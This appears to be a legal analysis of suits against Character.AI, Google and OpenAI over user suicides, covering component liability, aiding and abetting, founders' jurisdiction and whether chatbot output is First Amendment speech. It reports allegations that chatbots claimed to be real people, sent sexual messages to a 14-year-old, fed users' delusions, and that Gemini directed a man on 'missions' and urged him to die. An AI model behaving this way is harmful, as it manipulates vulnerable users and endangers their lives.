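- Without Google's processors, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product".
- Integrating the humanlike LLM made the app defective and caused Sewell's death, because he read too much meaning into its replies.

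The allegations about computing are the weakest, because a processor runs whatever model its customer loads onto it. Conway cited a case in which the judge found that a company had not substantially participated in integrating its seats into a Saturn car, even though it had designed them jointly with Saturn. If Google only rented out computers, it did less design work than the seat maker. But Conway thought the involvement Garcia alleged was considerable enough to distinguish Google from the seat maker.

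Three months later, Shazeer contradicted much of this in a sworn declaration, which Garcia attached to her Senate statement. He said the model built on research he had published while at Google but contained none of Google's trade secrets, proprietary code or proprietary data. He also said Microsoft and Oracle had supplied the vast majority of his company's computing power through March 2023. If he is right, Character.AI was open to the public for months without depending on Google's processors, and the model is close to the published technology that Conway said was not a component. But Shazeer was a defendant and a Google employee, and he signed the declaration nine days before Garcia's lawyers were due to question him. Even if he is right, Google's processors could have been running the app for most of the ten months that Sewell used it.

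#### Goldman's objection

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman reads the ruling as suggesting that anyone who supplies an LLM for another firm's app could be strictly liable for any harm the app causes. He fears that model makers would then stop letting outside developers build on their models, making an already concentrated industry more so. He says he doesn't know enough about product liability to judge how new the ruling is.

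The component rule has limits. Suppose a company supplies a general model with an instruction to tell users that it is an AI, and a customer deletes the instruction and sells the result to teenagers as a virtual girlfriend. The supplier should not be liable if the model was sound when delivered and the supplier had no part in the change. It would be more likely to be liable if its engineers had helped delete the instruction, or if the model kept claiming to be human even with the instruction in place.

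Goldman's fear is more realistic if judges treat humanlike conversation as the defect, because almost any chatbot model has that quality before a customer modifies it. Conway came close to this by identifying the model's "anthropomorphic nature" as the alleged defect. Matt Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, read the ruling even more broadly, telling Law360 that Google could be liable for supplying "the digital infrastructure" behind the app. On that reading, companies that only rent out computers would also be at risk.

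Other companies may face similar claims. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, have sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported their allegation that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions.

### Aiding and abetting

Garcia's second theory is that Google aided and abetted a tort by Character Technologies. To prove this, a plaintiff must show that the main wrongdoer committed a tort, that the defendant actually knew about it, and that the defendant gave substantial assistance.

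A defendant without actual knowledge is not liable, even if it was reckless or should have known. Most of the cases Conway cited involve banks and fraudulent customers, and a bank that overlooks odd activity on an account doesn't have actual knowledge. In *Perlman v. Wells Fargo*, by contrast, the bank's own investigator had examined a fraudster's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on. The appeals court held that the plaintiff's allegations could support an inference that the bank knew of the fraud.

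Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability tort, because strict liability doesn't depend on knowledge. Conway rejected this argument, reasoning that although a manufacturer's knowledge may be irrelevant to its own liability, a plaintiff can still prove that another company knew the manufacturer was selling a defective product. She held that Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA made it plausible that Google knew this.

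That inference is weaker than the one in *Perlman*. The bank's investigator had looked at the accounts used in the fraud, whereas Google's employees had studied Google's own model before Character.AI existed. Goldman points out that Conway could not consider evidence of what either company had done about the problem since 2021. If Google believed the problem had been fixed, it did not have actual knowledge.

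Insurance Journal repeated a report in The Information, citing an unnamed former employee, that Google warned Character Technologies in early 2024 that it might remove the app from its Play store over concerns about teenagers' safety. The startup then strengthened its filters. Such a warning may be more direct evidence, since it would show that Google knew of some danger in this app. But if Google gave it after Sewell died on 28 February, it would be weak evidence of what Google knew while he was alive. Threatening to remove an app also would not ordinarily count as assisting its maker.

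#### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

When considering substantial assistance, Conway had to deal with the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. The relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The justices rejected the claim, reasoning that providing a routine service to the public was not substantial assistance. Islamic State had been able to upload material "just like everyone else", and the companies' algorithms had matched that material with interested users like any other content.

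In the Garcia order, Conway distinguished Google's cloud services because they were available only to highly sophisticated parties and Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. She also mentioned the allegations about how much help Google gave, how long it lasted and how closely the companies worked together.

A supplier can sell the same service to a thousand sophisticated customers, so having such customers doesn't prove much. Tailoring the service to one of them matters more, but it would need evidence. Shazeer said in his declaration that his company had chosen Google Cloud after a competitive process involving another provider, which sounds like an ordinary purchase. Google still differed from Twitter because it had a financial stake in this customer, had employed its founders, and had refused to release their earlier chatbot. Garcia's lawyers added detail to the aiding-and-abetting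 claims in July 2025, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

Garcia also claimed unjust enrichment, which lets a plaintiff recover a benefit that the defendant cannot fairly keep. Conway rejected the argument that Google had benefited indirectly from models trained on users' data. She let Garcia pursue the allegation that Google had access to Sewell's own data, but noted that the evidence might prove it untrue.

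### Shazeer and De Freitas

The founders first argued that a court in Florida lacked personal jurisdiction over them. A court must have this authority over a defendant before it can decide whether that person did anything wrong. Shazeer swore that he had never lived or done business in Florida, and Garcia didn't dispute it. She argued instead that Character Technologies was the founders' alter ego, so the company's dealings with Florida counted as theirs.

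To use this exception, a plaintiff must show that the owners controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. Courts are reluctant to make these findings because limiting the owners' liability is a legitimate reason for forming a company.

Judge Conway thought Garcia's allegations could conceivably be enough to establish jurisdiction over the founders. Garcia alleged that they had personally coded much of the model, directed the company's staff and left the company a shell. Conway allowed 90 days for gathering evidence on jurisdiction, after which the founders could renew their motions. She left the question open, although Garcia's lawyers announced in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the founders were subject to the court's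 jurisdiction because of their personal involvement.

Shazeer renewed his motion in August 2025, after handing over about 430 documents. According to the motion, which is also among the papers Garcia gave the Senate, Character Technologies had a board, outside accountants and about 150 employees by the time he left. It had raised nearly $200 million, mostly from outside investors, and he had been a minority shareholder since about March 2023. He denied that Google's safety policies had anything to do with his leaving. He also argued that the alter-ego exception applies only if the company is resident in Florida, whereas Character Technologies is a Delaware corporation based in California.

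Garcia's lawyers replied that Character Technologies had never contested jurisdiction and that the court could apply this waiver to Shazeer. They also argued that jurisdiction extends to officers who personally take part in wrongdoing or direct it. The second argument fits the allegations better than the alter-ego theory, because a founder can design a dangerous chatbot even at a company that keeps proper accounts. But it is hard to reconcile with Garcia's earlier concession that, without the alter-ego exception, the court had no authority over the founders under either Florida's jurisdiction statute or the Constitution. The companies agreed to settle four months later.

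MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025) reported that the founders made the same objection in a Texas suit over harm to other children. According to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders can be sued in Texas for harming children, parents argue* (2025), the parents answered that the founders had dominated the company by, among other things, personally financing, designing and coding its product. The financing claim looks doubtful, since Shazeer swore that he invested none of his own money beyond his initial share purchase.

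Even if a court has jurisdiction over an executive, the plaintiff must establish personal liability. Officers are liable for torts they commit or direct, but not for a company's torts merely because of their jobs. The founders argued that Garcia had not alleged that they took part in any negligence. Conway replied that if she had jurisdiction over them, it would be because the company's acts counted as theirs, so she never examined what each man had done. In her Senate statement, Garcia quoted Shazeer as saying that he wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". This is evidence of haste, but it doesn't show that he knew of a danger to teenagers.

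### Sam Altman

The Raines sued in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, so they don't need an alter-ego theory to bring its chief executive, Sam Altman, before the court. They are suing him over decisions they say he made himself, to move up the launch of GPT-4o and to refuse safety staff more time.

California law allows this kind of claim. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a housing association's directors ordered a resident to remove outdoor lights she had put up after a burglary. An intruder attacked her after she switched them off. The California Supreme Court held that she could sue the directors personally for their own negligence, but not merely because they sat on the board.

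The Raines would have to prove that Altman knew, or should have known, that a shorter evaluation would put users like Adam at risk. Causation may be harder to prove, because several more weeks of the single-prompt tests they describe might not have revealed how the model behaved over months of conversation. Their case would be stronger if the safety staff had asked for time to test long conversations and Altman had refused.

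### Google's own chatbot in Gavalas

Google owns Gemini, so it can't say that the chatbot belongs to another company. Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in San Jose on 4 March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, who was 36. The suit appears to be the first wrongful death case over Gemini, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026).

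Jonathan lived in Florida and worked for his father's consumer debt relief company. He began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary purposes such as help with his writing. His family allege that its tone changed after he started using the voice version, Gemini Live. It talked as though it were influencing real events, such as deflecting asteroids from Earth, and called him its husband. By late September he was allegedly carrying out missions, on its orders, to free it. On one of these he went to a storage area near Miami International Airport, armed with knives, to intercept a truck that never came. The family say Gemini then told him that he could leave his body and join it in the metaverse. He expressed doubts about dying and worried about the effect on his family, but killed himself on 2 October.

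Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google sued for Gemini's alleged role in wrongful death of Jonathan Gavalas* (2026) lists claims including design defect, failure to warn and negligence. Gavalas's father also brought survival and wrongful death claims, and one under California's unfair competition law, according to Mealey's *Father Claims Gemini Encouraged Son's Delusion, Suicide* (2026). Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that his lawyers blame features that let Gemini seem sentient and sustain an immersive story for weeks.

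These claims don't depend on component parts or aiding and abetting, because Google made Gemini and offered it to the public itself. The design claim is also simpler than Garcia's in one respect, because Jonathan's family say he never asked for the persona Gemini adopted, whereas Sewell chose to talk to Daenerys. But because Jonathan was an adult, his family can't complain about missing age checks or warnings to parents, and a jury would judge his own conduct by the standard for an adult. The North Carolina couple who sued over their 13-year-old daughter's use of Gemini don't have these difficulties.

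A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that Gemini had made clear to Jonathan that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. On 15 May 2026, the company asked the court to dismiss the case. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reported Google's arguments that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not a suitable target for product liability and that Gavalas had no basis for his unfair competition claims. The plaintiffs answered that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (MLex, 2026).

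## Whether chatbot output is speech

The plaintiffs in Gavalas hope to defeat Google's First Amendment defence by arguing that Gemini's replies are not speech. If they are right, the amendment doesn't apply to the replies, and Google has to rely on its other defences. Even if the replies are speech, Google still has to show that the amendment bars the family's claims.

### Three claims about rights

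The claim that the First Amendment protects chatbots can mean that the chatbot has rights of its own, that the company speaks through it, or that users have a right to receive its words.

Nobody in Megan Garcia's case had argued "that AI chatbots have free speech rights", although the full headline of The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) includes those words. Judge Conway added to the confusion by writing in a footnote to the Garcia order that Character.AI is not a "person" and so the Bill of Rights doesn't protect it. Eric Goldman calls this a strawman in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, said in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that it knew of no case in which a party had claimed rights for an AI system.

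Some scholars take the idea more seriously. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton, two law professors, argued in 2016 that nothing in existing law rules it out. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the philosophical objections. One is that only conscious beings can have rights for their own sake, though other philosophers reply that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious. Another is that a chatbot can't assert anything, because losing credibility isn't bad for it. This debate matters little to the parents' cases, because the defendants are companies and their executives.

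A more conventional claim is that the company speaks through its chatbot. American companies have speech rights, so Character Technologies could have defended the Daenerys persona's lines as the company's own speech, the way a studio would defend a film.

Instead, it relied mainly on its users' rights as listeners. In a reply brief quoted by the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company said that listeners have a right "to receive speech regardless of its source". Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, pointed out that this argument let the court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators were speaking. According to Goldman, the argument also helps in defamation suits, because a company that hasn't claimed to publish its chatbot's replies can still deny publishing them. Claiming the replies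 as its own speech could weaken a company's defense under Section 230, which covers only other people's content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't cover TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech.

Goldman thinks the company gave up some of its best arguments this way, although he had not checked the briefs. The TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado that filed a brief against dismissal, says the defendants argued both that the output was protected speech and that a win for Garcia would violate users' rights. Either way, the company had to explain what its users were receiving. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) points out that it is unclear how a chatbot's words can be speech if they are not the chatbot's speech.

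### Listeners' rights in the Garcia order

Conway accepted that listeners have First Amendment rights. She quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers".

She then had to decide whether Character Technologies could rely on other people's rights. Courts normally don't allow this, but they make an exception when a party has a close relationship with the people who hold the right and something hinders those people from protecting it themselves. They apply the exception generously to sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a beer seller could challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men, who had to wait until 21 to buy weak beer that women could buy at 18. In *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), a lecturer convicted of giving contraceptives to an unmarried student could rely on the rights of unmarried people.

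Garcia's lawyers said the company could not assert its users' rights in this way. Conway disagreed in the Garcia order, reasoning that Garcia was trying to restrict the distribution of Character.AI, which put the company in much the same position as the beer seller.

The comparison is a little strange, because the person harmed was himself a user and his estate is suing. The company was really defending the interests of its other users. According to Calvert, Garcia had also asked for a court order changing how the chatbots interact with people, which the company said would make them less engaging. Such an order would affect other users directly, while damages would affect them only if the company changed the app in response, which it probably would. Goldman thinks the ruling is dangerous for the AI industry, but he is still "extremely uncomfortable" celebrating a right to receive content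 when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and used it for self-harm.

### The video-game analogy

Conway's ruling on users' rights allowed the company to make its argument, but the company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared Characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games and to the people a user meets on social media. The Supreme Court has given First Amendment protection to video games and to platforms' moderation of posts. Conway replied that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She thought the company had said that Character.AI resembled those media without explaining how.

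The main authority on games is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. Scalia reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world.

In AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025), Calvert argues that this settles the matter, because Character.AI also has characters and dialogue. He adds that users' influence on the replies makes no difference. Scalia had dismissed a similar point about games by citing *Sugarcane Island*, a 1969 children's book whose readers decide what happens by choosing which page to turn to.

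But an author wrote every page of *Sugarcane Island*. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) makes a similar point about *Papers, Please*, a game in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state. Its designer could include some random encounters, but had to make sure they didn't portray the regime as humane and wise, or the game would no longer convey the designer's view. Nobody wrote or checked the chatbot messages that Sewell read. The analogy works well if speech depends on what the audience experiences, but much less well if it depends on what an author meant.

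Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires an intention to express something. The defendants answered that courts look for intention only when deciding whether conduct is expressive. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), for example, a student had taped a peace symbol to an American flag and hung it from his window. Conway agreed that the requirement came from cases about conduct, but reasoned that judges use it to decide whether conduct is similar enough to speech, so speech itself must also be expressive.

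That step is open to doubt. Goldman says that stringing words together is "literally the definition" of speech, and that a court could reasonably question only who the speaker was. Conway's critics can also argue that judges need a test for flags because most things people do with flags have no message, while sentences almost always have one. But until recently, a person had meant almost every sentence that came before a court, so courts didn't have to decide whether words count as speech when nobody meant them.

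### Justice Barrett's concurrence

To decide whether the output was expressive, Conway turned to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media platforms moderate posts. The justices sent the dispute back to the lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms make expressive choices when they use their own guidelines to decide which posts to show.

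Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed and wrote separately about automation. If people at a platform decide to exclude a particular opinion and build an algorithm to remove it, she reasoned, the algorithm carries out their choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also imagined owners who "hand the reins" to an AI tool and tell it to remove hateful posts. She asked, but didn't answer, whether any human being has chosen to reject a particular view if an LLM decides what is hateful.

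Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the posts chosen by the AI tool than those chosen under a human policy. The comparison makes sense on the alleged facts, because nobody at the company chose the Daenerys persona's words or read them before Sewell did.

Critics object that Conway gave the concurrence too much weight. Goldman notes that it isn't law. Calvert adds that Barrett was discussing tools that sort other people's posts, while Character.AI produces new text, and that she was discussing the platforms' rights as editors, while Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech.

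The objection about users' rights is the stronger one, because a reader's interest in a message doesn't obviously depend on whether a person selected it. The objection about new text may help Garcia. When an AI tool removes some posts, the remaining ones still have human authors, but a chatbot's output may have none.

Brown questions whether automation removes human expression. He imagines a newspaper editor who tells the staff to print whatever readers find engaging, and argues that this instruction is as expressive as a decision to print what is enriching. Character Technologies could make the same argument about training its Characters to be engaging. But the editor has expressed a view about what newspapers are for, which is different from the message of any article in the paper.

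Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech, and the heading of that part of the order adds "at this stage". She cited another Florida judge who had declined to dismiss a claim at an early stage when the law was unsettled. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, announced that the First Amendment did not protect the outputs because there was no human intention behind them, but Conway had not decided that. Her ruling was closer to what a group of youth organisations had requested. In Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), they opposed dismissing such a novel case before the parties had gathered facts.

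Evidence about how the company's staff shaped the personas might have swayed her either way, but she never got to consider it. In a notice of 7 January 2026, quoted in *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026), the parties reported "a mediated settlement in principle".

FIRE had worried that even a tentative ruling could have a lasting effect. It cited *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 case in which an appeals court read Section 230 broadly. Hundreds of courts later followed that reading.

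### The argument for protection

Supporters of free speech protection for chatbot output point to the people who make the chatbot. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher. The publisher hires reporters and sets procedures for them, while the AI company chooses training data and uses human feedback to encourage some answers and discourage others. FIRE adds that users contribute too, because their prompts steer the model towards what they want to read. It also cites rulings in which judges refused to separate making a work from the work itself, including a 2010 case about tattoos. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) warns that denying protection would "excise human agency" from a new form of communication.

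Volokh and his co-authors admit that this part of the argument "may prove too much". A company also influences what it says by hiring and firing people, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect every dismissal. They also accept that chatbots produce text their trainers never contemplated, and say it may be hard to decide whether the creators' rights extend to it.

The next premise is that the words mean something to the people who read them. FIRE argues that arranging words into intelligible messages is about as clear an example of speech as there could be. Its lawyers note that even Garcia's complaint describes Character.AI supplying a story about Montana. Sceptics can answer that people also see shapes in clouds and hear the sea in a shell. Volokh and colleagues, who take this comparison from the law professor Dan Burk, reply that companies deliberately build AI models to produce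 text that humans understand.

The last premise is that listeners have rights, and Volokh and his co-authors consider this the strongest part of the case. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail. It relied on the recipients' rights because the sender was a foreign government. Dead people generally have no constitutional rights either, but a law against reading Machiavelli would violate the rights of his readers. They argue that the same should be true of a state law restricting AI output about abortion or criticism of the government.

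If listeners' rights are enough to protect chatbot output, it doesn't matter whether the company expressed anything. Supporters can concede that no engineer meant a particular reply and still say that users have a right to read it. But Eugene Volokh notes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that AI output would be subject to the same exceptions as human speech, including the one for defamation.

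Volokh and his co-authors also argue that people use AI to create their own speech, much as they use a camera to record the police. This argument is less relevant to Sewell and Adam, who were mostly reading private replies, although Sewell helped write the story he was in.

### The argument against protection

According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech, not "predictive text outputs". Peter Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, had argued at greater length the year before that when ChatGPT answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating.

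He considers the creators first. People who communicate through software choose a message and then work to make the program convey it. LLM makers, by contrast, want a program that can say almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a beetle that OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about. If Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, says its favourite Beatle is Paul when all its makers prefer George, they won't think it has failed.

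Even a company that wanted an LLM to convey one message would struggle to build it, because the model learns the rules that produce its replies from an enormous amount of text, and no programmer writes them. Human feedback can make the model kinder or more cautious, which Salib compares to bringing up a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the daughter says she loves Aunt Jennifer, nobody takes this as a statement by the mother, who may dislike Jennifer.

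Users aren't speaking through the chatbot either, in his view. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo and the haiku contains a mistake about the recipe, the mistake is Betty's. He also argues that the company's speech rights come from the people who make it up, so the company has no speech to claim if none of them has spoken.

This answers FIRE's argument about training fairly well. Salib accepts that training a model might be expressive, but he thinks the model's later replies are a separate matter. The tattoo case doesn't quite show that expressive training makes the replies expressive too, because a tattooist decides what the finished tattoo will look like.

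His argument is weaker for Character.AI than for ChatGPT. Someone had decided that the persona would be Daenerys, and the chatbot would be malfunctioning if it spoke out of character. Garcia also alleges that the company's designers made Characters stutter and otherwise seem human. She can argue that the company chose how Characters talk but not what they say, though a judge may find the two hard to separate in a love story.

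### Whether a listener's right needs a speaker

Scholars have not settled whether chatbot output is speech. In *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, Aswad (2026) writes that some rely on users' rights to receive information and create their own speech, while others would not extend the First Amendment to AI output on that basis. *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026) says that Massaro and Norton's case for protection also rests on the value of speech to listeners and a wish to limit government suppression.

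The two sides are closer than Salib's title suggests. He accepts that the First Amendment protects people's interest in listening to speakers who have no rights themselves, but says the protection is weaker. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) supports him. American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at a university. The Supreme Court acknowledged that they had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but allowed the government to refuse him a visa.

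So Salib and Volokh might both consider a law unconstitutional if it stopped chatbots from criticising the government. They would be more likely to disagree about a parent's claim for damages, where the strength of the free speech protection could decide the case. Salib writes mainly about safety regulations for very dangerous AI systems, so he doesn't explain how the weaker protection would apply to a suit like Garcia's.

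The best reply to the listeners' argument is that all its examples involve a human speaker. A foreign government's propagandist meant to persuade someone, and Machiavelli meant what he wrote. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the example of a tree falling in a forest, which doesn't produce speech even if someone hears the crash.

Volokh and colleagues answer that listeners have rights because of what they gain from a message, and they can gain just as much from a program. A voter persuaded by ChatGPT about climate change has read the same reasons that might have appeared in a newspaper column. This answer is good if the First Amendment exists mainly to let ideas reach people. It is less convincing if the amendment protects communication between people, because no person made the argument that the voter read.

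In a 2022 law review article, James Garvey tried to narrow the gap between people and AI systems by arguing that people often speak from unconscious emotion. Brown replies that people can still think about what they have said and disown it, and he doubts that an AI system can do this. Brown also points out that a right to information doesn't always favour less regulation, since a government might rely on it to require accurate answers. Garcia could make a related point about the Characters that claimed to be real people, because a boy has an interest, as a listener, in knowing whom he is talking to.

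### Four test cases

If a bot pastes a paragraph from a published novel into a conversation, both sides would recognise it as speech, since a person wrote it for readers. If an LLM produces the same paragraph by chance, Volokh would still treat it as speech, because the reader receives the same words. Salib would not, because the paragraph is no longer anyone's communication. His approach could therefore require a court to find out where a passage came from, which may be impossible when a model has memorised parts of some books. Context complicates even the copied version, since a novelist who wrote a love letter from one character to another never meant to send it to a lonely 14-year-old who believes that the sender loves him.

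A scripted crisis message is a notice that an employee writes, giving a crisis line's number, and that the software shows whenever a user mentions suicide. It is the company's own speech on either view, because a person chose the words and knew roughly who would read them. Parents want this message more than any other, and it is also the one the company can most clearly claim as its speech. If a state required the notice, the company might object that the state was forcing it to speak. Volokh and his co-authors suggest that some disclosure rules for AI may nevertheless be constitutional.

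Probably no employee foresaw the chatbot's last reply to Sewell, so Salib would say that the company didn't speak. The newspaper comparison doesn't help the company much here, because a reporter means what he writes even if the article surprises the publisher. Volokh's side would have to rely on Sewell as a listener. On their view, the reply was speech because he could clearly understand it. His understanding is also central to Garcia's case, since she alleges that he took the invitation seriously.

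A navigation device tells a driver to turn left in 200 metres. The words are intelligible and the driver wants to hear them, so they are speech under a broad version of the listeners' argument. They might also be speech under Salib's reasoning, because engineers write fairly predictable rules for choosing a route. It would be odd if "turn left" were the company's speech while a chatbot's essay on justice was nobody's. Another law professor, Tim Wu, draws a distinction that could avoid this result, between programs that people build to say something and those they build to do something, such as search engines. A navigation device mostly does something, but ChatGPT does both, sometimes in the same reply.

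Showing that chatbot output is speech would not by itself protect the companies from product liability. Jeppesen's charts showed pilots where the hills were, and judges still held that a chart could be a defective product. Similarly, if a GPS device directs a driver off a closed bridge, a court could accept that the direction was speech and still hold the manufacturer liable.

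## When courts allow damages for harmful speech

Even if a court rules that a chatbot's replies are speech, the parents could still win damages. The First Amendment leaves some kinds of speech unprotected, and courts occasionally allow negligence claims over speech outside those categories. Character Technologies answers that families have brought similar cases over songs, films and games, and lost. In a motion quoted by Calvert, the company says that courts have "consistently" dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly caused a minor's suicide. Calvert thinks a large body of precedent supports this.

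### Speech outside the First Amendment

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Few speakers meet this test for incitement. In that case, the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, for advocating violence. He had told a rally that there might have to be some revenge if the government kept suppressing white people. In 1973 the Court protected an antiwar demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because that meant an indefinite time in the future.

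The persona's last reply to Sewell fits the imminence requirement, since Garcia alleges, in a complaint that Calvert quotes, that he acted on it "just seconds" later. Intent is harder to show, because the reply invited him to come home and there is no allegation that anyone at Character Technologies read the exchange or meant him to die. Courts also haven't settled whether the test applies to suicide, which is not itself a crime.

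Obscene material is unprotected too, and the law defines it more broadly for children. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let New York punish a luncheonette owner for selling a 16-year-old two magazines with pictures of naked women, though adults could legally buy the same magazines. The Court relied on the same idea in 2025 when it upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites.

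Some of the sexual messages to Sewell might fall into this category. Even Reason's *A Teen Killed Himself After Talking to a Chatbot*, which warns that Garcia's suit could cripple the AI industry, calls them obscene speech to a minor under the Florida law she relies on. But that would not remove protection from the rest of the conversation. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi had sued over a civil rights boycott in which some people had used violence. The Supreme Court held that the merchants could recover losses caused by the violence, but not by the peaceful boycott. Garcia would similarly have had to connect her son's death to the obscene messages, not only to the romance around them.

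The exception for speech integral to a crime comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage and Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice peddlers in Kansas City had picketed a wholesaler to make it stop selling to non-members, an agreement that would have been a crime under Missouri law. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing because the signs were part of carrying out the crime. Blackmail and conspiracy also consist largely of words. The obvious crime to consider in the chatbot cases is assisting a suicide, but California and Florida punish only people who do so deliberately.

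### A song, a magazine and violent games

John McCollum was 19 and had serious emotional and alcohol problems. In October 1984 he killed himself after an evening of listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His family sued Osbourne and his record company, CBS, blaming the song "Suicide Solution". The California Court of Appeal ruled against them in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988).

Justice Croskey, who wrote the opinion, found no incitement. The song didn't order anyone to do anything at a particular time, and John was listening to a different record when he died. Croskey thought no rational person would take lyrics as literal commands. If Osbourne was saying that suicide is acceptable when life becomes unendurable, he was free to say it, because the idea "has a long intellectual tradition". This passage would help OpenAI more against the Habib family, who blame conversations about suffering and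 death, than against the Raines, who say ChatGPT helped Adam plan his suicide.

Croskey also rejected the negligence claim on ordinary tort grounds. He feared that a duty to protect troubled listeners would push artists towards work that offended nobody, so he required a very high degree of foreseeability, and a suicide years after the record was made wasn't foreseeable enough. He also read California's law against encouraging suicide narrowly, requiring that the defendant specifically intended the suicide and took a direct part in bringing it about. The Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992) reported that the US Supreme Court, without comment, let similar rulings for Osbourne stand in two Georgia cases. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent.

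In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1987), the Fifth Circuit reviewed a jury verdict over the death of Troy D., a 14-year-old who died after trying a dangerous sexual practice described in *Hustler*. The jury had found that the article incited him and had awarded a total of $182,000 to his mother and the friend who found his body.

The appeals judges reversed the award. The article had warned readers at least ten times that the practice was dangerous, so Judge Alvin Rubin didn't think it advocated the practice. He also doubted that such an article could ever be incitement, a doctrine he traced to fears about crowds. He quoted John Stuart Mill, who thought that the press should be free to say corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone who said it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. Rubin added that if negligence were enough, a publisher might be liable for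 an article about hang-gliding.

Judge Edith Jones agreed with the result only because of how the plaintiffs had handled their appeal. She argued that many of *Hustler*'s readers were adolescents, whom a warning might encourage, and that states should be able to protect children's lives by allowing damages. The parents in the chatbot cases would make much the same argument, but Jones was only one of three judges, and *Hustler*'s pornography was central to her reasoning.

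Michael Carneal, aged 14, shot three girls dead at his high school near Paducah, Kentucky. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), their parents blamed violent video games, pornographic websites and *The Basketball Diaries*, a film in which a character daydreams about shooting his classmates. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their suit. It thought Carneal's reaction was too unusual for the companies to have foreseen, and that his decision to kill broke the chain of causation. It also worried about letting juries regulate what children see. Unlike a statute, a verdict that a game company was careless contains no clear rule that a judge can examine to decide whether it restricts too much speech. The Florida State University suit, in which OpenAI has raised its own speech defence, resembles this case more closely than *Raine* does, because the gunman's victims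 weren't using the product.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court reviewed a California statute that banned the sale of violent video games to children. California wanted the justices to treat these games the way *Ginsberg* had treated sexual magazines. Justice Scalia refused because the country had no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, and he cited the gore in Grimm's fairy tales. California therefore had to show that its ban was necessary to serve a compelling interest. Scalia found the state's studies insufficient because they showed at most a correlation between playing violent games and small effects on aggression.

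*Brown* makes it hard for a court to rule that talk about suicide loses protection whenever the listener is a child. An advocate interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* compares using a chatbot to playing a video game. But in *Brown*, California wanted to restrict sales to every minor without proving that the games had hurt any of them, whereas the Raines have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to one boy's death before they can recover damages.

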